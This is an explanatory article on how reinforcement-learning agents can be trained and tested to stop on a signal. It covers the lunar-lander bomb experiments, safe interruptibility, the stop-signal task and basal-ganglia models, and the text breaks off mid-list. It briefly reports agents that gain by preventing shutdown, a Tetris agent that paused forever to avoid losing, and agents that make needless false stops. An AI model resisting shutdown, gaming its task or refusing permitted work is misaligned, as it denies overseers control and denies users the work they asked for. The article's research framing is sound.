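# Teaching a deep reinforcement-learning agent to stop on a signal

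## What does it mean for an agent to stop on a signal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks with many layers store what the agent has learned. An agent may need to stop partway through a task because of a hazard in the environment, a cue in a laboratory task, or a command from a person. If it was trained only to complete the task, it will tend to complete it anyway. Researchers who study stopping look for networks and training rules that let a stop signal (the observation or command that should make the agent stop) override the go policy (the behaviour the agent has already learned and follows by default).

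In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, for example, a standard test program for reinforcement learning, a simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen and the agent has to land it on a pad by firing its engines. In *Soft Actor-Critic with Inhibitory Networks for Faster Retraining*, Ide, Mićović and colleagues (2022) added a bomb that appears above the pad in half of the episodes, while the craft is already descending. An agent that has learned only to land must now steer around it.

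### States, actions, rewards and values

An agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, along with the next state. The lander's state has eight values: two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the rate of rotation, and a yes-or-no value for each leg showing whether it is touching the ground. Ide and colleagues add four more for the corners of the bomb's box. These hold dummy negative numbers until the bomb appears, so the agent has no warning of it. In the simplest version of the program, the agent has four possible actions. It can do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. In the bomb version, it chooses two continuous throttle settings instead.

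In the bomb version, moving from the top of the screen to the pad earns 100 to 140 points, each leg that touches down earns 10, and a safe landing earns 100. The agent loses 100 points for crashing and 150 for hitting the bomb. It also loses 0.3 points per frame for firing the engine and 0.1 for elapsed time, which favours a quick finish. An episode, meaning one complete attempt, ends when the craft lands, hits the ground or the bomb, or reaches 1,000 steps.

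The agent aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward. Distant rewards usually count for less: a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting is also equivalent to assuming that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. The bomb experiments also set γ to 0.99, which implies a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

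A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy. The Q function, written Q(s, a), gives the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Neither function represents instructions separately, so unless some other mechanism responds to a stop signal, the signal affects the agent only to the extent that training has linked it to these expected returns.

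### How agents learn what to do

Value-based agents learn Q and then choose whichever action has the highest Q in the current state. The best-known method is Q-learning. After a step from state s to state s′, with action a and reward r, it makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old estimate. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. If s′ ends the episode, its value is zero, so the step is worth only the reward. Information about a reward therefore travels backwards, one step at a time. In a small grid world in *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ at 0.9, the first episode to reach the goal gives the last move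 a value of 1, the second gives the move before it 0.9, and the third gives the move before that 0.81.

A table of Q values is enough for a grid world. For video games, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used a neural network to estimate Q and trained it on samples from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past transitions. Training on random samples is more efficient than training on consecutive frames because consecutive frames are strongly correlated.

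Finding the action with the highest Q is easy when there are four actions but awkward when the agent controls continuous throttles. Actor-critic agents avoid this search by using two networks. The actor outputs an action, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that Q-learning aims directly at the values of the best possible policy, while an actor-critic method learns the values of the actor's current policy. The bomb experiments used soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for keeping actions somewhat random so that the agent keeps exploring.

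Learning is on-policy when the agent estimates the value of the policy it is following, and off-policy when it estimates the value of a different policy, such as the best one known. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. A close relative, Sarsa, is on-policy because its update uses the action the agent takes next. A replay buffer requires off-policy learning because older versions of the policy generated its data. The distinction matters for stopping because a person or a safety device may choose the agent's action for it. Sarsa would then use the imposed action to estimate the value of the previous step, as if the agent had chosen it, while Q-learning would still use the best action.

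### Why a trained agent carries on

The lander in the bomb experiments first trained without any bomb. It needed about 250,000 steps to reach an average score of 200, the level at which the Farama Foundation counts an episode as solved. It learned to assign a high value to descending towards the pad because descending had always led to reward. When a bomb appears in its path, the agent can still fly well, but nothing it has learned links the bomb's coordinates with a loss, so it has no reason to change course. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related failure, in which an agent in changed conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal, for instance by skilfully avoiding obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

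With further training, the agent learns from the penalty, but slowly. In an invented example, a Q-learning agent just above the bomb values further descent at 80 and hovering at 40, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The first collision ends the episode with a reward of −150, and the update lowers the value of descent from 80 to 57. A second collision lowers it to 36.3, which is finally below the value of hovering. These updates correct only the last step before impact. The values of earlier steps, where the craft still had room to turn, fall later, as further updates carry the loss back to them. With a neural network, one update changes the values of many states at once, which can speed up learning but can also lower the value of descent in states where there is no bomb.

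Old experience can leave new experience underrepresented in training. If an engineer kept the buffer from the first training, it would hold 250,000 bomb-free transitions alongside the first 1,000 with a bomb in them, and random batches of 64 would include, on average, about one bomb transition in every four batches. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that uniform sampling gives every stored transition equal importance. A later variant, prioritised replay, samples transitions with large prediction errors more often, which would ease the imbalance.

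Even after the agent has learned the risk accurately, the expected penalty for a collision must outweigh the expected reward for landing. Counting only the two large terms, +100 for landing and −150 for hitting the bomb, descending has a positive expected reward as long as the chance of a collision is below 40 per cent. An agent that ignored the bomb's coordinates would face a bomb in half of its episodes. If half of those bombs lay in its path, it would hit one in a quarter of all episodes and still average 37.5 points.

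A designer can raise the penalty, but this may make the agent worse at its task. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explored this trade-off in a navigation task with extra requirements, each with its own penalty weight. When the weights were too low, the agent ignored the requirements, and when they were too high, it neglected the task. One requirement, to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, hardly interfered with navigation, and every weight tested was enough to enforce it. When the agent also had to stay out of lava, which interfered much more, most of the resulting policies either broke a requirement or navigated poorly. A stop signal is more like the lava requirement, because stopping interferes with a task more than almost anything else could.

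The network may also have become harder to teach. Deep reinforcement-learning agents progressively lose the ability to adapt to new data, even when their networks have spare capacity, according to the studies that *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews. The precise cause of this plasticity loss remains unknown. It is also hard to test for directly, so *AltNet* (2025) uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity. Neither paper deals with stop signals, so any estimate of how much plasticity loss contributes to an agent's persistence would be a guess.

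### Four things that "stop" can mean

The simplest meaning is to do nothing. This is a poor choice for the lander, because gravity still acts when the engines are off, and a craft above a bomb falls onto it. Doing nothing is safe only where the environment doesn't change dangerously while the agent is idle. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small, board-like test environments in which an idle agent is safe. Even there, it can score lower than an agent that reaches its objective unsafely, because the performance measure covers the task as well as safety.

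The lander needs to take a different action, steering aside and then landing, so a successful "stop trial" in the bomb experiments ends with the craft on the pad. The experiments are therefore evidence about how an agent changes its path to a goal under a penalty, but they don't show whether it would give up the goal itself.

An agent may also pause and later resume. A lander could hover until a temporary hazard cleared, losing at most 0.4 points a frame, or 40 points over 100 frames, which is far less than it would lose in a collision. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), treat a human operator's intervention in a similar way. A separate policy takes control for a while, perhaps to step back from a cliff or halt all motion, and then the agent's own policy resumes. An interruption is a period in which something other than the agent's own policy determines its actions.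 A pause needs some condition for ending it, or the agent can use it to avoid the task. Orseau and Armstrong cite an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Stopping or freezing unnecessarily is over-inhibition, and a test that counts only successful stops would not detect it.

Finally, shutdown ends the episode, so the agent receives no further reward. Leike and colleagues observe that if shutdown gives a return of zero, the agent can do better by preventing it when it expects a positive return and by causing it when it expects a negative one. For example, shutdown would deprive a lander of a 100-point reward if it were a few steps from landing, but would spare it a 100-point penalty if it were about to crash. In their own off-switch test, an interrupted agent must instead stay in its cell until the episode ends, losing a point at every step.

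The source of the signal matters as much as the response. A hazard carries its own penalty. The bomb's −150 is part of the reward, so ordinary training pushes the agent to avoid it. In the stop-signal task, a laboratory test in which a cue sometimes appears and the subject must cancel a response already under way, the cue itself does no harm, and obeying it is rewarded only if the experimenter arranges that. A person's command may have no counterpart in the reward at all. Leike and colleagues represent that gap with a performance function, a second score that the agent never observes. When this score differs from the reward, they call it a specification problem. Learning to avoid bombs from a penalty therefore doesn't show that an agent would obey an order it could ignore without penalty.

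### Where inhibition can be added

An inhibitory module is any added network or rule meant to suppress or replace the go policy. Ide and colleagues put theirs in the critic. One critic continues to evaluate the landing, a second learns to evaluate states in which the bomb matters, and both train the same actor. The module is used only during training, and the actor then flies the craft without it. They also considered switching between two complete policies, but judged that this would require training more policies within a more complex hierarchy.

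Other designs use a gate that passes or blocks the go policy's action at each step while the agent runs. The go policy can stay as it is, which suits an agent that people can't or don't want to retrain, but the gate needs a sensible action to replace any it blocks. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) describes a related design in models of human thought. One network learns a simple default policy and another learns goal-directed departures from it, with a penalty that keeps the second close to the first. The penalty protects useful habits, but it would also strongly discourage a sudden stop, since a stop departs sharply from habit.

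Inhibition can also be implemented through the parameters that govern how the agent learns, such as the learning rate and the discount factor. In *Brain-inspired meta-reinforcement learning cognitive control in conflictual inhibition decision-making task* (2022), Robertazzi and colleagues used an outer learning system to continuously adjust the parameters of an inner one while the agent practised withholding or cancelling a motor command.

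The remaining place is the rule for learning from interrupted experience. A person or a gate stops the agent, and the rule determines what it learns from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong want the rule to provide safe interruptibility, which means that the agent learns neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. An agent that keeps learning while a gate overrides it also needs a suitable rule.

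### The single-network baseline

A simpler alternative to adding a module is to give the ordinary agent the stop signal as an extra input and continue training. For the lander, this means twelve state values instead of eight, with the bomb penalty included in the reward. In principle this can be enough, because once the state includes the bomb's position, a sufficiently large network can represent a policy that descends when the way is clear and turns aside when it is not. Sandbrink and Summerfield give some general support for this view. They start from the worry that training drives a network towards a fixed solution, and conclude that expressive networks trained by trial and error alone can be much more flexible than researchers had thought possible. A module for this kind of task is therefore worth adding only if it speeds up learning, makes stopping more reliable, or does less damage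 to the original skill.

Ide and colleagues ran this baseline with ordinary soft actor-critic. Starting from the trained lander's weights, the agent began to avoid the bomb after about 300,000 steps and could mostly complete the task by 500,000. An agent trained from scratch needed more than 1.25 million steps, so the landing skill helped even though it conflicted with avoiding the bomb. During retraining, performance dropped markedly around step 50,000 when the bomb appeared in 75 per cent of episodes, and less when it appeared in 50 per cent. The researchers think that learning to avoid the bomb probably interfered with landing. Given enough training, the single-network agent's performance converged with that of the agent with inhibitory networks. On this task, then, adding a module could shorten training and avoid the early drop, but it made little difference to final performance.

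The baseline also has to be strong. The figures of 300,000 and 500,000 steps come from an agent that received an extra penalty for being close to the bomb, and the same agent did better without that penalty. Comparing a module with the weaker version would make the module look better than it is. Similarly, if a designer writes a rule that makes the module take over whenever a bomb appears, the module starts with knowledge that the single network has to learn from the reward, so some of the module's advantage may come from the rule rather than the architecture.

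## How is the ability to stop measured?

To find out whether an inhibitory module is better than a single network, researchers need a measure of stopping that an agent can't score well on just by acting slowly or cautiously. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people and animals since the 1940s. They mostly use two laboratory tasks, one for withholding an action and the other for cancelling it.

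### Withholding and cancelling

In the go/no-go task, the subject must respond to one stimulus but not another, for example by pressing a key for an O but not for an X. The main measure is how often the subject wrongly responds to the X, according to *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*. Because the X appears in place of the O, the subject only has to withhold an action that has not yet begun.

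In the stop-signal task, every trial starts with a go cue, such as an arrow that indicates whether to press the left or right key. On a minority of trials, a stop signal, often a tone, follows the cue, and the subject must cancel a response that is already under way. The time between the go cue and the stop signal is the stop-signal delay (SSD). People can usually stop if the signal comes soon after the arrow, and usually fail if it comes just before they press the key. The bomb in the lander experiments appears during the descent, so that test is closer to the stop-signal task than to go/no-go.

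Subjects can succeed either by cancelling the action after the signal arrives (reactive inhibition) or by slowing down beforehand because they expect a signal (proactive inhibition). Most stop-signal experiments are designed to measure reactive inhibition and discourage proactive inhibition.

### The race between going and stopping

When a person stops successfully, nothing happens, so there is no response to time. Logan and Cowan solved this problem in 1984 with the race model, which Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan review in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (2018). The go cue starts a go process and the stop signal starts a stop process. The two run independently, and whichever finishes first decides the outcome. The time the stop process needs is the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). In the simplest version SSRT is constant, and the subject responds on a stop trial whenever

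go reaction time < SSD + SSRT

The probability of responding at a given delay is therefore the share of go reaction times shorter than SSD + SSRT:

P(respond | SSD) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = SSD + SSRT

Here f is the distribution of reaction times on ordinary go trials. The inhibition function is this probability plotted against SSD, and it rises from 0 at very short delays to 1 at very long ones.

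Under the formula, the raw success rate also depends on how quickly the subject responds to the go cue, so it is a poor measure of stopping. If a subject has an SSRT of 220 ms and the delay is 250 ms, the stop process finishes 470 ms after the go cue. If 60 per cent of the subject's go responses take less than 470 ms, the subject fails to stop 60 per cent of the time. If the subject then slows every response by 50 ms, and 40 per cent of the original responses took less than 420 ms, the failure rate drops to 40 per cent, although the subject cancels actions no faster than before. Lappin and Eriksen observed this kind of slowing in 1966, in participants who kept their response rate constant as the delays changed.

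*Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) defines two parts of independence separately. Context independence means that the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal appears. Stochastic independence means that, within a trial, the speed of the go process is unrelated to the speed of the stop process. If both hold, responses made despite a stop signal should be faster on average than ordinary go responses, because only the faster ones finish before the stop process.

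That prediction sometimes fails. *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021) found serious failures at short delays, across fast and slow responses, sounds and images, and hand and eye movements. The paper attributes them to a failure of context independence, but Colonius and colleagues show that a link between the speeds of the two processes could produce the same pattern, and that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Task design can worsen the problem. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, the stop signal replaced the arrow, so a short delay also left less time to see which way the arrow pointed. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* examined 8,464 subjects and found that escaped responses were slower than go responses for 524 of them (6.2 per cent). That comparison detects only severe violations, so the true share may be higher.

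### Estimating SSRT

Researchers can't observe SSRT, but they can work it out from three things they do observe: the go reaction times, the delays, and how often the subject responds on stop trials. The recommended procedure is the integration method:

SSRT = (the go reaction time at the percentile equal to P(respond | stop signal)) − mean SSD

Suppose that 40 per cent of stop trials end in a response. According to the race model, these are the fastest 40 per cent of go responses, which came before the stop process finished. The stop process must therefore have finished at about the 40th percentile of go reaction times. If that percentile is 420 ms and the stop signal came on average 200 ms after the go cue, SSRT is 420 − 200 = 220 ms. *A Bayesian Mixture Modelling of Stop Signal Reaction Time Distributions* (Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical SSRT of about 200 ms for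 young adults trying to stop a continuous action such as typing.

A simpler method subtracts the mean SSD from the mean go reaction time. It is popular because it is easy, but a few very slow responses can distort the mean. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, compared the two methods in simulations and found the integration method generally less biased and more reliable. When a subject doesn't respond on a go trial, they substitute the longest reaction time instead of dropping the trial. Otherwise a subject who often failed to respond would appear faster on go trials than they really were.

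Neither method can distinguish a slow stop process from one that never started. If a subject misses the signal on some trials, the response rate goes up and the estimated SSRT is too long. Verbruggen and colleagues suggest adding some trials on which the go cue and the stop signal appear at the same time. A subject who still responds on those trials had plenty of time to stop, so the stop process probably never started, which they call a trigger failure.

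### The staircase and the share of stop trials

If all stop signals came at one fixed delay, the task might be trivial for some subjects and impossible for others. Most experiments therefore use a staircase, in which the computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop, usually by 50 ms, and shortens it by the same amount after each failure. The delay settles where success and failure are about equally likely. Varying the delay makes the signal harder to predict, and the staircase yields a reliable SSRT from fewer trials. Because the procedure pushes everyone towards a 50 per cent success rate, that rate no longer distinguishes one subject from another.

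The consensus guide makes 12 recommendations. The go task should be a simple choice, such as left or right, and the stop signal should be easy to notice. Researchers should tell participants not to wait for the signal and remind them between blocks. They should include at least 50 stop trials to compare groups, and more to get dependable estimates for individuals. They should not estimate SSRT if a participant responds on fewer than 25 or more than 75 per cent of stop trials, or if escaped responses are slower than go responses.

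Verbruggen and colleagues also recommend putting stop signals on 25 per cent of trials. If the signals are much more common, people begin to wait for them. People who wait have less of an action to cancel, so the task becomes more like a go/no-go task and the estimates of SSRT become less reliable.

Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of frequent signals directly in *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*. In their first experiment, 41 participants completed some blocks with stop signals on 20 per cent of trials and others with signals on 50 per cent. The average results were as follows.

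| | 20% stop trials | 50% stop trials |
|---|---|---|
| Go reaction time | 427 ms | 500 ms |
| Go trials with no response | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Mean stop-signal delay | 185 ms | 260 ms |
| Responses on stop trials | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| SSRT | 235 ms | 224 ms |

Participants slowed their go responses by 73 ms, but their stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) fell by only 11 ms. The staircase offset most of the slowing by lengthening the delay before the stop signal, so the success rate hardly changed. A second experiment with 46 participants gave a similar pattern. Most earlier studies, many of them small, had found no significant effect on SSRT. Proactive control therefore seems to speed up stopping a little, but its main effect is to make people slower to go.

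### Stopping as a decision under uncertainty

The race model describes how often people stop, but it doesn't explain why they slow down when stop signals are frequent. *A rational decision making framework for inhibitory control* (Shenoy, Rao and Yu, 2010) explains this by treating stopping as the best decision available to someone who is unsure what they are seeing. *Rational Decision-Making in Inhibitory Control* (Shenoy and Yu, 2011) describes this decision model in detail.

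At each moment the subject has noisy evidence about which way the arrow points and whether this is a stop trial. It uses the evidence to update both probabilities, and then either goes or waits one more step. If it keeps waiting until the deadline, it has stopped. The cost of a trial has three parts:

- c for each unit of time before the trial ends,
- c_s for responding on a stop trial,
- 1 for a wrong response, or no response, on a go trial.

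If r is the share of stop trials and T is the time at which a trial ends, the best policy minimises the average cost:

L = c · E[T] + c_s · r · P(response | stop trial) + (1 − r) · [P(wrong response | go trial) + P(no response | go trial)]

During a trial, let p be the subject's current probability that this is a stop trial, and e the probability that its best guess about the arrow is wrong. The expected cost of going at time t is then

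c·t + c_s·p + (1 − p)·e

The penalty for waiting is the expected penalty when the subject chooses as well as possible from the next step onward. The calculation works backwards from the deadline, where the only penalties left are for the elapsed time and for a possible missed go trial. The subject goes as soon as going has a lower expected penalty than waiting.

The simulations in *Statistical learning and adaptive decision-making underlie human response time variability* (Ma and Yu, 2015) use c = 0.002, c_s = 0.4 and a deadline of 50 steps. With these values, suppose that at step 20 the subject is 90 per cent sure that this is a stop trial and has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the arrow. Going costs 0.04 for time, 0.36 for the risk of failing to stop and 0.01 for the risk of misreading the arrow on a go trial, or 0.41 in total. Waiting until the deadline costs 0.1 for time and 0.1 for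 the chance that this is a go trial, or 0.2 in total, so the subject should stop. If the subject is only 10 per cent sure that this is a stop trial, going costs 0.17 and waiting until the deadline costs 1.0, so the subject should respond at some point, though perhaps not yet.

When stop signals are common, p is higher from the start of the trial. Going early is then more likely to be an error, so the subject should collect more evidence before responding. The model therefore predicts that go responses slow down as stop signals become more common, and in Ma and Yu's simulations response time rose almost linearly. It also predicts slower responses when the subject expects the signal to come late, because a short wait without a signal is then only weak evidence that none is coming.

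Ma and Yu tested both predictions on 20 people, who saw stop signals on about a quarter of trials at delays between 100 and 600 ms. The overall frequency stayed the same, but by chance some stretches contained more stop trials than others. The researchers used each person's recent trials to calculate what an ideal learner would expect next. People responded more slowly when that learner would have expected a stop signal, and when it would have expected the signal later. The relationship was statistically significant for 18 of the 20. On average, the two expectations accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in reaction times after the researchers grouped similar trials. Grouping removes much of the trial-to-trial noise, so they account for less of the variation between single responses.

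Shenoy and Yu's model has no separate stop process with its own finishing time, but when they applied the usual estimation procedure to its simulated behaviour, they still obtained an SSRT, which changed with the penalty for failing to stop. Human SSRTs changed in the same way in an experiment that varied the rewards. They concluded that SSRT reflects a trade-off between going and stopping, as well as how quickly a person processes the signal, and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait. They also found that a race model could closely match the optimal model's behaviour if they adjusted the race model's settings for each penalty, so a good fit to the race model is weak evidence for a separate stopping mechanism. A later revision, *Stop paying attention*, adds an explicit Stop action alongside Go and Wait.

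### Applying the measures to artificial agents

SSRT is informative about people because their responses vary and their nervous systems take time to cancel an action. Neither may be true of a simulated agent. Suppose an agent has no randomness, receives every observation at once and chooses again at each step. If it always presses the key at step 10 and needs one step to react, it stops when the signal arrives by step 9 and fails when the signal arrives later. Its inhibition function is therefore a single jump, and its SSRT is one step, which reflects the length of the simulator's time step more than the agent's ability to stop.

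The fighting-game agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted in two frames, or 33 ms, compared with more than 200 ms for people. OpenAI's system for the battle game Dota 2 reacted in 167 to 267 ms, about the human range, because it acted only on every fourth frame and based each action on the previous observation (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A simulated brain with its own internal delays, such as the one in *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011), can have a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) in a sense closer to the human one.

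For most artificial agents, then, the difficulty of stopping has to come from another source, such as momentum. The lander's actor can change the throttle in one step, but the craft keeps falling until the engines have cancelled its speed. A test should therefore record both when the agent changes its action and when the danger has passed.

*At Human Speed* (2018) added a fixed lag between choosing an action and carrying it out, and found that performance fell drastically as the lag grew. Delay can also be part of the agent's design. Many robot policies use action chunking, in which the network outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before its next observation. If a stop signal arrives after the first of ten such actions, the robot may still carry out the other nine. Matzke and colleagues report that in people, the stage at which a response can no longer be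 cancelled is very brief and comes very late. In a robot that uses action chunking, this stage can take up most of the movement.

Shorter chunks would let a robot react sooner, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which very short chunks lower performance and intermediate lengths work best. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the length to the situation, with single actions ideal when things are changing quickly. Agents left to choose for themselves may not make that adjustment. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026), agents playing *Street Fighter II* learned how many frames to let pass between decisions and consistently chose high numbers, with little or no regard for the state of the game.

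If the stop signal is a light that flashes for only one step, and the agent's network receives only the current observation, the agent may stop for that step and resume at the next. To stay stopped, it needs either a memory of the signal or a gate that stays closed until something opens it.

The last source of difficulty is incentive. In the earlier example from the decision model, the subject was 90 per cent sure of a stop trial, and going cost 0.41. If the penalty c_s is zero, going costs only 0.05, which is less than the 0.2 for waiting until the deadline, so the subject goes despite having detected the signal almost perfectly. In a laboratory task, the experimenter can correct this by raising c_s. A designer would have to add such a penalty for ignoring a person's command.

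The race model also assumes context independence. There is little reason to expect this of a single network that takes the stop signal as an input, since its whole way of acting may change when the signal appears. A gate fits the model better, provided that the go policy doesn't receive the signal and keeps proposing the same actions. Comparing the SSRTs of the two designs could therefore be misleading, even on the same task.

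### What a test should report

A useful test has to measure over-inhibition and lost reward as well as how often the agent stops, because no single number covers all three.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Stop success by delay | Share of stop trials on which the agent stops, separately for each delay |
| False stops | Share of trials without a signal on which the agent stops or freezes |
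| Lost task reward | Fall in average return on trials without a signal, compared with the original go policy |
| Proactive slowing | Extra time on trials without a signal when signals are possible, compared with blocks where they never occur |
| Resumption | Share of interrupted tasks that the agent finishes after it is allowed to continue, and the time it takes |
| Unfamiliar signals | Stop success with signals that were not used in training |

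Tests should vary the delay deliberately and compare the results fairly. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, makes the same change either before the robot starts on an instruction or after it has begun, with the same history up to that instruction. Any difference in results therefore comes from the timing, which resembles the difference between withholding an action and cancelling one already under way. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for language-model agents, includes both kinds of case but doesn't match them in this way. It pairs tasks that the agent should carry out with similar ones that it should not. In 63 per cent of the pairs, the reason to hold back is detectable at the start, and in the remaining 37 per cent it emerges only as the agent works.

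False stops need their own score because an average can hide them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave language-model agents analytical tasks in which they should continue at some points and stop at others because a prerequisite had failed. When the instructions explicitly permitted stopping, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 per cent at the points where it should stop, but fell from 82 to 67 per cent at the points where it should continue. If the two kinds of point had been equally common, overall accuracy would have risen from 52.5 to 73 per cent despite the extra false stops.

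*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control computers and robots, argues that evaluations should report reaction delay, wasted actions and the frequency of interventions alongside success rates. To measure proactive slowing, a tester also needs blocks in which no signal can occur. The agent must be able to tell which kind of block it is in, because otherwise it has no reason to behave differently.

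Resuming a task after an interruption has received less attention. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) interrupts a navigating agent with another task and scores the agent on both that task and its return to its original route. The agent must resume from wherever the interruption left it, so replaying the rest of its old plan may not work.

An agent trained with one red square as its stop signal may have learned to respond only to that square. To check this, testers can change the colour, shape or position of the cue, or the wording of a command, and include some trials on which the new signal is present from the start. If the agent fails even on those trials, it has probably not recognised the signal, and faster reactions would not help.

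## How do brain-inspired agents learn to cancel an action?

The race model treats stopping as a process that takes a certain time, but it doesn't specify what carries it out in the brain. Neuroscientists attribute much of it to the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Some researchers have simulated this circuit to explain human stopping, and others have used parts of it in artificial agents that learn from reward. The stop signals in these simulations are laboratory cues that don't represent a hazard or a person's command.

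### Three pathways through the basal ganglia

By default, the output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and hold back any movement that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is preparing. To act, the brain has to quieten the output cells for one movement. Three pathways from the cortex affect these cells:

- The direct pathway releases a particular action. "Go" cells in the striatum, the main entry point to the basal ganglia, inhibit the output cells for that action.
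- The indirect pathway suppresses a particular action. "NoGo" cells in the striatum inhibit the external globus pallidus, a structure that normally restrains the output cells. Without that restraint, the output cells for the action fire more.
- The hyperdirect pathway briefly holds back all actions. It bypasses the striatum, which makes it fast. The cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus, which in turn excites the output cells for every action at once.

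A simplified rule combines the three. Action i goes ahead when

G_i − N_i > θ + h(t)

Here G_i and N_i are the Go and NoGo activity for the action, θ is the usual threshold, and h(t) is the temporary increase in that threshold from the hyperdirect pathway. Suppose G_i is 0.7, N_i is 0.1 and θ is 0.5. The difference between G_i and N_i is 0.6, so the action goes ahead. If N_i rises to 0.4, this action stops and the others are unaffected. If h rises to 0.3 instead, every action with a difference below 0.8 has to wait until h fades. An agent that relied on h alone could resume the action soon after the signal.

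Experiments provide direct evidence for the first two pathways. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia*, by Wiecki and Frank, cites studies in which researchers used light to stimulate one type of striatal cell at a time. Stimulating direct-pathway cells increased movement, and stimulating indirect-pathway cells reduced it. However, some anatomical studies found that virtually all striatal cells connect to the external globus pallidus, including those that also connect to the output cells. In their paper on *CBGTPy*, a software toolkit for simulating these circuits, Clapp, Bahuguna and colleagues (2025) warn that the idea of rigidly parallel pathways may be outdated.

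### Pausing when several actions compete

Frank (2006), in *Hold your horses*, simulated the circuit with four possible responses to see what the subthalamic nucleus contributes. When a stimulus appears, several responses become weakly active in the simulated cortex, and their combined activity excites the subthalamic nucleus. By about cycle 20 (cycles are the simulation's small time steps), the nucleus is driving the output cells so strongly that early Go signals can't overcome them. Frank calls this a "Global NoGo" signal.

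The subthalamic nucleus also excites the external globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return. By about cycle 35, this feedback has turned off the global signal. At about cycle 40, a Go signal silences the output cells for one response, and that response goes ahead. A late NoGo signal can cause a second surge in the subthalamic nucleus around cycle 60, which may end the movement.

The network learns which response to release from the outcomes of its own responses, without being given the right answer. This feedback comes through simulated dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. After a correct response, a burst of dopamine excites the Go cells for that response and suppresses its NoGo cells, which strengthens the Go connections. After an error, a dip in dopamine has the opposite effect.

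To test the pause, Frank trained networks on four cues, with 150 trials for each. The best response earned a reward 80 per cent of the time for two cues and 70 per cent for the other two. He then presented an 80 per cent cue and a 70 per cent cue together, a combination the networks had not seen. Networks without a subthalamic nucleus had learned the single cues as well as intact networks had, but they chose the 70 per cent response as often as the 80 per cent one. They responded by cycle 50 however hard the choice was, while intact networks took longer over hard choices.

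A brief pause can therefore improve a decision by giving the evidence for each option time to build up. But in this experiment, competition between responses causes the pause. Frank did not give the network a stop signal, and its task always requires a response eventually.

An earlier version of the model, which Frank also describes, is more relevant to why a go policy persists. He raised the background level of dopamine to simulate medication for Parkinson's disease. The network learned its first task normally but had trouble when the rewarded response changed. The extra dopamine masked the dopamine dips that should have followed errors, so the NoGo cells couldn't learn to oppose the old response.

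### What happens when the stop signal arrives

Wiecki and Frank extended this circuit to eye movements. In their model, an eye movement begins when activity in the superior colliculus crosses a threshold. They first simulated a task in which the subject must look away from a stimulus that suddenly appears. Strong built-in connections make the network start a movement towards the stimulus. A slower layer, representing part of the prefrontal cortex, combines the location of the stimulus with the rule to look away. It then excites the NoGo cells for the wrong movement and the Go cells for the right one. While both movements are active, another area detects the conflict and excites the subthalamic nucleus, which delays both.

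Wiecki and Frank report that the network made errors on about 15 per cent of these trials, and almost none when it only had to look at the stimulus. Most errors occurred when the prefrontal layer was slow and the first movement had already crossed the threshold. In a comparison version, the subthalamic nucleus took its input from the superior colliculus instead of the conflict detector. The nucleus's activity then no longer differed between easy and hard trials, and came too late to delay the choice.

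For the stop-signal task, Wiecki and Frank added a layer representing the right inferior frontal cortex, with a connection to the subthalamic nucleus. A stop signal appeared on 25 per cent of trials. A stop trial has three stages:

1. A stimulus on the left or right excites the matching movement, and its Go cells begin to release it.
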